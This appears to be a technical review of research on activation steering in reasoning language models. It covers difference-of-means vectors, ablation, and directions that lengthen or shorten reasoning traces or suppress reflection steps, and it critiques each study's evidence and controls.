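# Steering and scaling the components behind reasoning in language models

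## What it means to change a model's reasoning from the inside

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. It generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the text between its start-of-thinking and end-of-thinking tokens is called the reasoning trace. OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models popular in 2024. Researchers have since found directions, attention heads and weights inside these models that affect how they reason and for how long. Researchers can change a trace by weakening or strengthening these components, without ordinary retraining.

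"Reasoning" is a technical term here. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, cautions against assuming that these models reason as people do, and defines reasoning models by the trace alone. His account of their training helps explain why trace length became a problem. In the recipe DeepSeek published with its R1 model, a program checks the final answer and awards 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, with a further reward for format. The trace itself is neither rewarded nor penalised. A model trained this way learns to backtrack and correct its own mistakes, but no part of the reward favours stopping early.

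### Too long and too short

Overthinking is continued reasoning that does not improve the answer or makes it worse. To measure it, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, split each response into steps at the line breaks and found the first step containing the correct answer. They then divided that step's number by the total number of steps, so a ratio of 1 means that the model stopped as soon as it had the answer. In one problem from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model had the correct answer after 500 tokens and then generated another 452. Across three open-weight models, over half of the responses continued after the step where the correct answer first appeared. Qwen3-8B, the most capable of the three, did not do substantially better than a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

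We can compute this ratio only in hindsight, because it requires the correct answer, which a model partway through a problem doesn't have. Checking that would be redundant after a correct answer can also fix a wrong one. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) show their model s1-32B counting two r's in "raspberry" and about to end its trace. When they appended the word "Wait", it recounted and found three.

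The success of short responses also doesn't show that shortening a response helps. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the shortest answers of QwQ-32B, another open-weight model, beat randomly chosen ones by two percentage points with 31% fewer tokens. But that work selected short traces and did not shorten long ones. When Muennighoff and colleagues resampled s1-32B until its traces fell under a set limit, accuracy was higher for tighter limits. They suggested that this is because short traces tend to be those in which the model took the right approach from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and the backtracking that follows. If so, traces are long partly because the model had difficulty with the problem, and shortening them may do nothing to reduce that difficulty.

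Shortening reasoning too much lowers accuracy. On MATH-500, a training method called AdaptThink cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response from 4,882 tokens to 2,563, and accuracy fell from 83.2% to 80.4%. Huang and colleagues trained the same model with their own method, based on a sampling procedure called SAGE, and got 84.8% with 2,915 tokens. So the loss depends on how the reasoning is shortened, though these two results aren't enough to fully explain it.

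SAGE keeps several partial traces, extends each by a whole step, and retains those with the highest average log-probability per token. It accepts a trace when the end-of-thinking token appears. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a token-by-token version raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and shortened its traces from 3,126 tokens to 2,213. When the end-of-thinking token appeared on a retained path, it consistently ranked first among the candidates. Huang and colleagues conclude that models "implicitly know" when to stop. A more modest reading is that the model's probabilities carry information about whether a trace is complete, and that ordinary sampling makes poor use of it. Both readings give a reason to look for that information in the model's internal computation.

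### Layers, the residual stream and attention heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 of them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture of this process on which later work relies. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it:

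h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

The running sum is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation, written h, which can contain tens of thousands of numbers in large models. After the last layer, the model converts the final sum into a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

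Of the two terms on the right, the MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms each token's vector separately, while attention moves information between tokens. Attention consists of units called attention heads that run in parallel. For the current token, a head computes a matching score against each token up to that point, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of vectors it has computed from those tokens. It then adds a transformed version of that average to the current token's stream. Because the heads' outputs are added together, a researcher can multiply one head's output by a factor without rescaling the others.

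Intervening is easy because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. An addition persists until a later layer cancels it, and later layers process the sum in the same way whether the addition came from a layer or a researcher. The change also affects later parts of the reasoning trace. Attention heads at later tokens copy from the altered activations, and if the change leads the model to pick a different token, everything it generates afterwards depends on that token.

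Trace length is especially sensitive to this. A trace ends when the model generates the end-of-thinking token. If, to simplify, that token had a probability of one in 2,000 at every position, the average trace would be 2,000 tokens long. Raising the probability to one in 1,000 would halve the average, although no single step would look different to a reader.

### Three operations on an activation

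The first operation is to add a vector:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength, a number the researcher chooses. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes a popular way to obtain v called the difference of means. The researcher averages the activations over examples of one behaviour, averages them over examples of a contrasting behaviour, and subtracts the second average from the first.

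The second operation rescales something already present. Let u be a vector of length one. The dot product h·u measures how much of h lies along u, so h consists of the part (h·u)u and a remainder at right angles to it. Multiplying the first part by a factor k and keeping the remainder gives

h′ = h + (k − 1)(h·u)u

A factor above 1 amplifies the part along u, and a factor between 0 and 1 weakens it.

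Removal, also called ablation, is the case k = 0, which leaves h′ = h − (h·u)u.

A two-dimensional example shows how these operations differ. Suppose that activations average (3, 1) in long traces and (1, 1) in short ones. Only the first coordinate differs, so the difference of means is v = (2, 0), and the unit vector in the same direction is u = (1, 0). The table applies each operation to two activations, one with a nonzero component along v and one with none.

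| Operation | h = (1.5, 2) | h = (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.5v | (2.5, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Double the part along v (k = 2) | (3, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Remove the part along v (k = 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

Adding moves every activation by the same amount, while scaling changes each activation in proportion to the component already present. Scaling therefore cannot create a component that is absent, and amplifying a negative component makes it more negative. Removal sets the first number to 0, but short traces average 1, so the result lies beyond the typical short trace, in a region that neither group occupies on average. Adding −0.25v to (1.5, 2) instead gives (1, 2), whose first number matches the short-trace average.

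The size of α means little without the lengths of v and the original activation. In the example, 0.5v has length 1 and the original activation has length 2.5, so the added vector is 40% as long as the activation. The same vector would hardly change an activation of length 100. *From Stories to Features* (2026), a study of steering with concept vectors, scales v to length one and multiplies it by the average activation length at the chosen layer, so that a given α means roughly the same thing in different layers and models.

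There is a further complication, because transformers rescale the stream before each component uses it, in many models by dividing the vector by a quantity proportional to its length. *Centered Ablation* (2026) derives what scaling does to that length. Written with k, the squared length becomes

‖h′‖² = ‖h‖²(1 + (k² − 1)κ²)

where κ is the cosine of the angle between h and u. For h = (1.5, 2), κ² is 0.36, and doubling the part along u raises the squared length from 6.25 to 13. The second number is still 2, but as a share of the vector's length it has dropped from 0.80 to about 0.55. An operation that touches one direction on paper thus turns down everything else once the model rescales. This is one plausible reason why very strong interventions damage the output.

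A researcher must also choose the layer, the tokens at which to intervene and the sign of v. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) describes methods whose vector points from verbose to concise reasoning, so a positive strength shortens the trace, the reverse of the example above. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), which added a direction at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average output rose from 155 to 283 tokens as the strength increased, compared with 227 with no intervention. The study did not measure accuracy. Barez and colleagues treat such results as evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but warn that the added vector may disturb several features at once or change the behaviour through an unintended mechanism.

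### Controls from the outside, and who can use which

Most people who want more or less reasoning use controls that don't directly alter the model's activations. Commercial developers train effort settings into their models. Raschka counts five or six for each size of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI lists values from "none" to "max", depending on the model. These settings guide the amount of reasoning but don't fix it, since the models also use fewer tokens on simpler tasks, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide. A user can instead ask for brevity in the prompt, but the model may not comply. When Muennighoff and colleagues stated a token limit in the prompt, s1-32B kept to it in two of five evaluation runs, and when they limited the number of steps, it wrote fewer but longer ones. Software can enforce a limit exactly by inserting the end-of-thinking token, after which the model answers from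 the reasoning it has produced so far. To lengthen a trace, software blocks that token and appends "Wait". This helped raise s1-32B's score on a 2024 mathematics contest of 30 problems from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems, but the benefit levelled off by the sixth repetition, and blocking the token too often sent the model into loops. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found the gains erratic, with accuracy rising at the fourth "Wait" and falling at the fifth. Adding or scaling a vector can't set an exact token count, but it can be applied by degrees and may target a particular kind of reasoning, such as the expression of doubt, whereas a token limit cuts off whatever comes last.

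The three operations require access to a model's activations while it is running. Anyone who has downloaded the weights has that access, and a small model needs only modest hardware. Only the provider has it for a hosted model. Customers can write the prompt and perhaps choose an effort setting, but they usually cannot insert tokens into the reasoning trace. Nearly all the published evidence therefore comes from open-weight models. Most of it uses mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Outsiders cannot test whether the same directions exist in the largest hosted systems, or whether a provider already adjusts them.

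## Directions that set how long a model reasons

Reasoning models tend to write longer traces for harder problems. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a model plans the length of its trace before the trace begins, and that this plan is a single direction in the model's activations whose magnitude sets the number of tokens.

### Predicting length from the question

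Their first experiment used a linear probe, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. They recorded the activation at the start-of-thinking token, after the model has processed the question but before it generates any reasoning, and trained the probe to predict how many tokens the trace would contain. The questions came from MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. On problems outside the probe's training data, the correlation between predicted and actual length exceeded 0.8 in all five main models, which were QwQ-32B and four R1-Distill models (Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1). Predictions were more accurate in deeper layers.

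To find a direction behind the predictions, they averaged the activations at the start-of-thinking token for each difficulty level from 2 to 5 and subtracted the average for level 1. This gave four difference-of-means vectors. At the layer where the vectors were most closely aligned, their cosine similarity was about 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The vectors also grew longer with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens that the harder problems required.

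Some of this agreement arises because all four vectors subtract the same level-1 average. Even if the five averages were equally far from one another, the cosines would be 0.5. The observed 0.99 is far higher, so the averages lie nearly on a line, in order of difficulty. The alignment was slightly weaker in a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, where the level-5 vector had cosines of 0.90 to 0.94 with the others.

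### Adding and subtracting the vector

To test whether the direction affects length, Sheng and colleagues averaged the four vectors into one and added it at every layer and every token. They tried steering strengths from −0.2 to 0.2 in steps of 0.05. On mathematics problems, negative strengths shortened the trace and generally lowered accuracy, while positive strengths lengthened it. The final answer after the trace stayed about the same length. They tested the Llama model, which was more sensitive, at strengths a tenth as large.

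The vector appears to affect reasoning length largely by changing how likely the model is to produce the end-of-thinking token. The model computes a score for every token, called a logit, and then converts these scores to probabilities. Adding c to a token's logit multiplies its odds by e^c. Subtracting the vector raised the logit of the end-of-thinking token, and adding the vector lowered it. The effect on this token was much larger than on randomly chosen tokens or on the token that ends the whole output.

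To test whether changing that one logit would have the same effect, Sheng and colleagues multiplied it by 0.8 or by 2. With a factor of 0.8, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 16,159 tokens, close to the limit of 16,384, and solved almost no problems. With a factor of 2, the 7-billion-parameter model's traces shrank from 3,393 tokens to 1,013, but its final answers grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and its accuracy fell from 92.2% to 56.2%. The other four models hardly changed. They conclude that the shift in the logit results from planning rather than causing it.

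This test is too crude to support that conclusion. Multiplying a logit has a different effect at every position. A factor of 0.8 lowers a logit of 30 by 6, which divides the token's odds by about 400. If the logit is negative, the same factor raises the odds. A fairer test would add the same amount to the logit as the vector does. The paper also cites changes in the logits of words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" as a sign that the control is not superficial. But the reported change for "Wait" is below one ten-millionth even at the strongest setting, which is too small to affect the text.

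The next table shows accuracy in percent without steering and with steering at a moderate positive strength. AIME 2024 is the 30-problem contest on which Muennighoff and colleagues tested s1-32B. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad-level problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.77 → 83.00 | 28.33 → 29.58 | 44.41 → 44.67 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92.17 → 92.65 | 50.42 → 55.00 | 58.13 → 58.80 |
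| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 93.67 → 94.05 | 61.25 → 67.08 | 62.19 → 63.02 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.05 → 94.67 | 63.75 → 67.50 | 63.46 → 64.11 |
| QwQ-32B | 95.90 → 96.03 | 65.42 → 66.67 | 31.25 → 31.25 |

The AIME gains look largest, but they come from only 30 problems. Each model attempted each problem eight times, so the gains amount to 3, 11, 14, 9 and 3 more correct attempts out of 240. If all the attempts were independent, the difference between two runs would have a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, and only two of the five gains exceed that. The noise on these particular problems is probably smaller, since a model solves some of them almost every time and others almost never. But 30 problems are still too few to show reliably how large the gains would be on other problems. If the researchers chose the strength using these same problems, picking the best of four positive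 values would also inflate the gains.

The Llama model gives a sense of how erratic the scores are. At its four positive strengths, in increasing order, AIME accuracy changed by −0.2, −1.9, +3.5 and +2.7 points. In favour of the paper's reading, all five models in the table improved on AIME and none got worse on anything. I would call this weak evidence that modest lengthening helps on hard problems. (QwQ-32B's score on OlympiadBench, far below that of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, suggests a fault in generation or grading.)

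Outside mathematics, trace length did not always increase with steering strength. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B averaged 6,366 tokens without steering, 886 at −0.2 and 5,137 at +0.2, so strong steering in either direction shortened its traces. For the 32-billion-parameter version, steering at −0.2 cut the average to 266 tokens and accuracy from 55.8% to 17.4%. Shorter reasoning alone should not lower accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of these outputs probably contained no usable answer. On easy material, such as level-1 MATH-500 problems and general-knowledge questions, negative steering shortened traces considerably without lowering accuracy.

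### Planned length or perceived difficulty

Sheng and colleagues call their direction a pre-allocation vector, but they built it from difficulty levels rather than trace lengths. Hard problems differ from easy ones in topic and wording as well as trace length. The averages would line up the same way if the activations encoded only how hard a question looks and later computation turned that apparent difficulty into extra tokens.

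The probe's correlation can't separate these possibilities. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows that such scores can mislead when they are computed across problems. Bulut studied predictions of correctness, measured by the probability that a successful attempt receives a higher score than a failed one, where 0.5 is chance. A difficulty estimate that ignored the reasoning trace reached 0.873 on 192,000 outputs from R1. Bulut's reconstruction of a published probe that needs only the first four tokens reached 0.849 across problems, but 0.496 between attempts at the same problem.

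The same concern applies to length. A probe that uses only the question predicts the same length for every attempt, so a high correlation shows that length depends on the question, which the link between difficulty and length already implied. A more informative test would compare the probe with a baseline that uses the problem's difficulty level, topic and text length, similar to the baseline Bulut used for correctness. Another test could measure how well the probe predicts length among problems of the same difficulty level.

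Several findings suggest that much of what the direction encodes is difficulty. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) used linear probes to look for human-rated difficulty in 60 model variants, many of them not trained for long reasoning. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned counterparts. On programming problems, the two groups' activations behaved differently during generation, but difficulty probes on the prompt showed no matching difference. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that as models reason at greater length, the number of tokens tracks human-rated difficulty more closely, and tracks it better than it tracks the model's own chance of failing. A direction for human-rated difficulty would therefore predict length well even if the model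 never planned a length.

The steering results are consistent with both readings, since a model that uses apparent difficulty to decide when to stop would also respond to the vector. Sheng and colleagues report no control that adds a random vector of the same size at the same places, so it is unclear how much of the change in length depends on this particular direction.

The vector is added at the start-of-thinking token and at every later token, which is another problem for the planning claim. If the reasoning length is set at the start-of-thinking token, changing the activation there should be enough to change the length. Adding the vector at every later token shows that the direction can influence stopping throughout the trace, which would be true whether or not the length was set at the start. The results support the weaker claim that activations differ along one direction between hard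 and easy questions, and that pushing along that direction usually changes how long the model reasons.

### Steering towards or away from the end

One way to hold difficulty constant is to compare different points in the same solution. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) prompted models from the Llama 3.1 8B family to begin each step with the word "Step" and put a marker before the final answer. They recorded the activation just before each step and the answer marker, mostly on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Linear probes could distinguish the steps from one another and from the point where the model was about to answer. Sun and colleagues call the region around that last point the termination-related subspace.

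Their steering vector points from the earlier activations towards this region:

v = average over steps k of [h(just before the answer) − h(just before step k)]

They computed these differences within each problem and then averaged across problems. A positive strength shortens the reasoning by pushing the model towards answering, and a negative strength prolongs it. The signs are reversed in Sheng and colleagues' experiments. They steered five layers at a time, either in the middle of the network or at the end. The paper is unclear about which tokens they steered. It describes an addition just before the answer marker, but its estimate of the compute required assumes an addition at every token.

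Reasoning length changed almost monotonically with steering strength up to a magnitude of about 0.8. Accuracy changed by only about 1% at magnitudes up to 0.4, and fewer than 1% of outputs contained loops at magnitudes up to 0.5. Past 0.8, the output could still get longer, but the model began to repeat the content of its steps without making progress.

This may happen because the vector makes stopping less likely without giving the model anything new to work out. On a four-step problem, a model that can't finish has little left to do except repeat itself. If an experiment reports only token counts, looping outputs would look like successful lengthening, so researchers also need to count termination failures (outputs that loop or reach the token limit without finishing).

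Small pushes did little harm and may have helped slightly. When Sun and colleagues steered the last five layers at a strength of −0.05, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 0.45 points, or about six of the 1,319 test questions. The gain rose to 0.76 points when they steered only the 12% of problems that a separate predictor had flagged as likely to be answered wrong. Inserting "Wait, let me double check" before every answer lowered accuracy by 30.5 points. The word "Wait" had helped s1-32B, but that model had been trained to write long traces. Most of these experiments used Llama's instruction-tuned model, whose median solution had four steps. We don't know whether the same thresholds would hold for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens, or for a vector of a different length.

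### From wordy to terse reasoning

A trace can also be long because each step takes many words. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, learn a vector from 100 pairs of verbose and concise traces. They optimise the vector with a contrastive objective instead of subtracting averages. Objectives of this type give each text an energy, which is typically lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. The optimiser adjusts the vector to favour the concise trace in each pair. Normalising the energy by length prevents the comparison from favouring a trace merely because it has fewer tokens.

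A second term limits how far the vector may change the model's predictions. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for original probabilities p and steered probabilities q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

with the sum running over all possible next tokens. The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing, and it grows as the two distributions move apart. Keeping it within a fixed budget during training is meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

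Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) used a simpler method in an earlier paper with the same title. They took 50 problems from the target dataset and had the reasoning model write a verbose solution to each. They instructed GPT-4o to write concise versions using mathematics and as little English as possible. They then ran both versions through the reasoning model, took the activation at the last token, and computed the difference between the verbose and concise means. They added this vector to one layer at every generated token.

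Their limit determined the steering strength. If a is the rate at which the logits change as the vector is added, and we ignore curvature, the KL divergence is at most α²a²/4. Setting this bound equal to a budget ε gives

α = 2√ε / a

The full formula includes a curvature correction that reduces the strength. With the budget of 0.001, the change in the logits has a length of at most about 0.063, so the odds between any two tokens shift by less than 10%.

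If steering only raised the probability of stopping by a tenth at each token, the average trace would be only about a tenth shorter. The reported reductions are several times larger, probably because small changes accumulate. Every different word alters what follows, and the added vector also changes the activations that later tokens draw on. KL divergence adds up along a sequence, so a budget of 0.001 per token permits a total of 2 over 2,000 tokens, which allows the whole trace to change considerably. The formula's constants are also estimates from 50 activations, so the true divergence may exceed the budget at some tokens.

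The 2025 paper reports the following results for three models, with the percentage reductions computed from its token counts.

| Model | Benchmark | Tokens | Reduction | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 3,984 → 1,543 | 61.3% | 88.8 → 89.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 1,080 → 536 | 50.4% | 88.6 → 88.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 3,554 → 2,353 | 33.8% | 89.2 → 89.2 |
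| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 2,610 → 850 | 67.4% | 89.1 → 89.3 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 4,508 → 2,222 | 50.7% | 93.8 → 94.2 |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 1,530 → 830 | 45.8% | 96.5 → 96.4 |

The 2026 version reports reductions of up to 69.4% with accuracy maintained, across models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It adds three benchmarks to the two in the table: LiveCodeBench for programming, a harder variant of GSM8K, and the algebra questions of AQuA-RAT. Because 69.4% is the best single result, the table's range of about one third to two thirds is a better guide to typical reductions.

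Prompting alone can achieve some of this reduction. The 2025 paper compares its method with Chain of Draft, a prompt that asks for at most five words per step. With that prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 550 tokens on GSM8K and 1,852 on MATH-500. With steering, it averaged 536 and 1,543. The gap was larger for QwQ-32B, which used 3,400 tokens on MATH-500 with the prompt and 2,222 with steering.

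Both versions report that the 8-billion-parameter model ran about 2.7 times faster on MATH-500, but the token counts in the 2025 paper would account for a speed-up of only about 1.5 times. Accuracy is also hard to compare across studies. The unsteered Llama model scores 89.2% on MATH-500 here and 82.8% in Sheng and colleagues' tests, a gap much larger than any accuracy change in the table. The two groups used different generation settings, which may partly explain the gap.

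The direction seems to generalise between sets of mathematics problems. Azizi and colleagues found a cosine of 0.92 between the vectors from MATH-500 and GSM8K, and using the GSM8K vector on MATH-500 gave 1,631 tokens at 88.8% accuracy. In a sweep of steering strengths on the 7-billion-parameter model, small values shortened traces with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy had dropped significantly by the time the strength reached 0.5.

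### What the three contrasts measure

All three vectors shorten or lengthen reasoning, but they come from different comparisons. Sheng and colleagues compare different questions before the model starts reasoning, so their vector can pick up anything that distinguishes hard problems from easy ones. Sun and colleagues compare two points in the solution to the same problem, which removes those differences and captures progress through the solution. Their vector may also capture the format, because one of the two points always comes just before an answer marker.

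The wordy and terse texts in each pair answer the same question, and both activations come from after the solution is complete, so difficulty and progress should not differ much between them. But the concise traces in the 2025 paper came from GPT-4o, so the vector may partly encode the difference between its writing and the reasoning model's. The pairs also differ in more than wording. In one example, both versions add three polynomials and reach the same answer, one in 603 tokens and the other in 251. The longer version spells out each addition in English and also stops to check its work. A vector built from such pairs could shorten traces by removing filler, checks, or both.

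A vector that only makes the wording terser should reduce the tokens per step but not the number of steps, while a vector that moves the model towards its answer should reduce the number of steps. Testing this requires measuring both quantities, because the total token count could fall in either case. Computing all three vectors in one model and measuring the cosine similarity between each pair would also show how far they overlap.

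Researchers have also built length directions from other contrasts. ThinkEdit, a method for editing weights, compares long traces with short ones, and *The Halt Vector* (2026) trains an adapter to reproduce the effect of steering towards a stop. Others have tested whether length steering still works in compressed models. Some methods divide the steps within a trace by function. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* describes one that counts steps that reflect or change approach as verbose and steps that calculate as concise, so its vector targets particular kinds of reasoning and shortens the trace as a result.

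## Directions and features for backtracking, doubt and other reasoning steps

To steer one kind of reasoning step, such as backtracking or expressing doubt, researchers first have to find where it occurs. They split the reasoning trace into pieces, label each piece by its function, and compare the activations at pieces with the relevant label to the activations elsewhere. This comparison gives a steering vector for that kind of step. The vector's quality is limited by the accuracy of the labels, which come from another language model in some studies and from a short list of keywords in others.

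### Labelling sentences with another model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, compared 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 with 100 answers from GPT-4o. They then chose six labels: restating the task, deducing, adding outside knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty, and backtracking, which they define as abandoning the current approach for another. GPT-4o applied these labels to the traces.

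Some sentences fit more than one category. One example is the riddle "What has cities but no houses, forests but no trees ..." The answer is a map. GPT-4o labelled a sentence beginning "Wait, perhaps it refers to something" as backtracking. It labelled "Maybe it's a city without residential buildings, but that doesn't fit perfectly" as testing an example, although that sentence also raises an idea and drops it.

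On 100 tasks, five R1-Distill models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models. A larger share of the distilled models' sentences expressed uncertainty, backtracked or tested examples. Both groups used similar shares of their sentences to restate the task and to deduce, so Venhoff and colleagues did not test steering on those two behaviors.

To build the vectors, they used 500 tasks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in ten categories, from mathematical logic to creative problem solving. For each labelled passage, they averaged the activations over its opening tokens and the token just before it, since a model may commit to a behaviour before writing its first word. The vector is a difference of means:

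v = average activation in passages with the label − average activation over the whole dataset

They then scaled v to the length of the average activation, so that vectors for different behaviours have the same size.

This procedure gives one vector per layer. To choose among them, the researchers used gradients to estimate how much adding each vector just before a labelled passage would change the model's next-token predictions. The estimated effect peaked in the middle layers, so they chose layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, layers 15 to 18 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and layers 24 to 29 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They excluded the Llama model's earliest layers, which also scored highly, because the vectors there closely resembled the model's initial representations of particular tokens and might only make a word such as "Wait" more likely.

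On 50 new tasks, adding a vector generally raised the share of tokens showing the corresponding behaviour, and subtracting it lowered that share. This held for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing across the distilled models. The vectors for uncertainty and backtracking had a moderate positive cosine similarity, so steering one probably affects the other. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the models encode these behaviours as linear directions.

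The experiment measured behaviour but not accuracy, and it had no matched random control. Responses stopped at 1,000 tokens, which is short for these models. GPT-4o labelled the text used to build the vectors and also the text used to judge their effects. If it mistook a turn of phrase for backtracking, a vector that only produced that phrase would look successful. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes mislabelled passages.

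### SEAL: fewer checks and changes of approach

In *SEAL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the labelling model with keyword rules. They split each trace at blank lines and sorted the steps into three types. A step that starts with "Alternatively" or contains a phrase such as "another approach" is a transition, in which the model changes its approach. A step that starts with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "let me check" is a reflection. Every other step counts as execution, the ordinary work of solving the problem.

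They ran the model on 1,000 training problems from MATH and recorded the activation at the blank-line token of each step. Their vector is

S = average over execution steps − average over reflection and transition steps

During generation, they add S to the activation at every blank-line token, at a steering strength of 1. The intervention therefore acts only between steps, just before the model generates the start of the next one. They use layer 20 in the two smaller models and layer 55 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

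The next table gives results on MATH-500 with and without SEAL. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random according to the model's probabilities.

| Model | Decoding | Tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | greedy | 4,526 → 3,154 | 67.0 → 78.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | sampling | 4,021 → 2,976 | 79.9 → 81.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | greedy | 3,389 → 2,661 | 85.8 → 89.4 |
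| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | sampling | 3,334 → 2,695 | 89.7 → 91.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | greedy | 2,113 → 1,716 | 90.4 → 91.0 |
| QwQ-32B | sampling | 3,650 → 3,160 | 91.1 → 92.5 |

The paper's headline gain of 11 points comes from the first row. Switching the same model from greedy decoding to sampling, without steering, gains 12.9 points. Greedy decoding tends to send small models into loops, and Chen and colleagues note that SEAL keeps the model from endlessly rechecking its work, so much of the 11-point gain probably comes from the model failing to finish less often. With sampling, SEAL's gain shrinks to between 1.4 and 1.7 points, or seven or eight problems out of 500, while the token savings of 13% to 26% mostly remain.

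The programming results are more convincing. With sampling, accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 49.7% to 56.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 76.2% to 82.8% for QwQ-32B. In the greedy runs, a vector built from mathematics problems also raised scores on these programming tasks, so it captures something the two domains share.

The direction of steering matters, since weakening execution instead of reflection reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.8% to 65.0%. Accuracy also did not always rise as reflections became rarer, so suppressing as much reflection as possible was not the best policy.

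Chen and colleagues also found that, among problems of the same difficulty level, wrong responses contained more reflections and transitions than correct ones. They take this as a sign that too much reflection can harm performance, but the extra reflection, like long traces in general, may instead result from the model's difficulty with the problem. The steering experiments are better evidence because they vary the amount of reflection on the same set of problems.

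### Keeping only the boundaries that recur

Keyword rules assume that the activation before a "Wait" carries a signal that the model is about to reflect. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues tested this assumption on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). They found 541 places in 100 traces where the keywords marked a reflection or transition. At each place, they cut off the trace and had the model generate ten new continuations of up to 128 tokens. Each place's stability score is the fraction of its continuations in which the behaviour appeared again.

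The model never reflected at 292 of the 541 boundaries. The average score was 0.167, and only 36 boundaries (6.7%) scored 0.8 or higher. The researchers describe most keyword matches as coincidental, but the test doesn't fully support this, because a model that reflects in three attempts out of ten still reflects in those three. The low scores show that the activation at that point had not yet determined what would come next, which is reason enough to doubt its value for building a vector.

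Zhuang and colleagues model the activation at a boundary as

h = zδ + context + noise

where δ is the direction of the behaviour, and z is 1 if the model has committed to the behaviour and 0 if it hasn't. Averaged over many boundaries, the first term becomes p̄δ, where p̄ is the average probability of commitment. A p̄ of 0.167 leaves about a sixth of the full signal. Their remedy is to discard every boundary that scores below 0.8, which raises p̄ to about 0.9. They also remove four directions that encode the content of the question, which they find by running the questions through the model without any reasoning.

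The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with greedy decoding and two limits on output length.

| Method | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 18.2% | 60.8% |
| SEAL | 42.6% | 73.4% |
| Filtering and content removal | 50.4% | 78.4% |

At the shorter limit, filtering alone reached 49.6% and content removal alone 44.2%, so filtering accounts for most of the gain. At the longer limit, responses with the new vector had about as many reflection keywords as those with SEAL (10.7 against 10.3 per response, down from 39.1) and were slightly shorter. The same vector also raised the scores of two related models of the same size, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B from 66.2% to 81.6% and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview from 72.6% to 81.2%. Both scores were higher than with SEAL.

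These scores depend heavily on the token limits, because a model that reasons more briefly is more likely to finish within them. The best score here, 78.4%, is below the 79.9% that the same 1.5-billion-parameter model reached without steering in the SEAL experiments, where it used sampling and had a higher token limit. The researchers also chose the cut-off of 0.8 by its accuracy on MATH-500 itself, which gives their method a small advantage.

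As a control, they built five vectors from random sets of 36 boundaries. These averaged 42.5% at the shorter limit, almost exactly SEAL's score, so the improvement comes from which boundaries they kept, not from using fewer of them.

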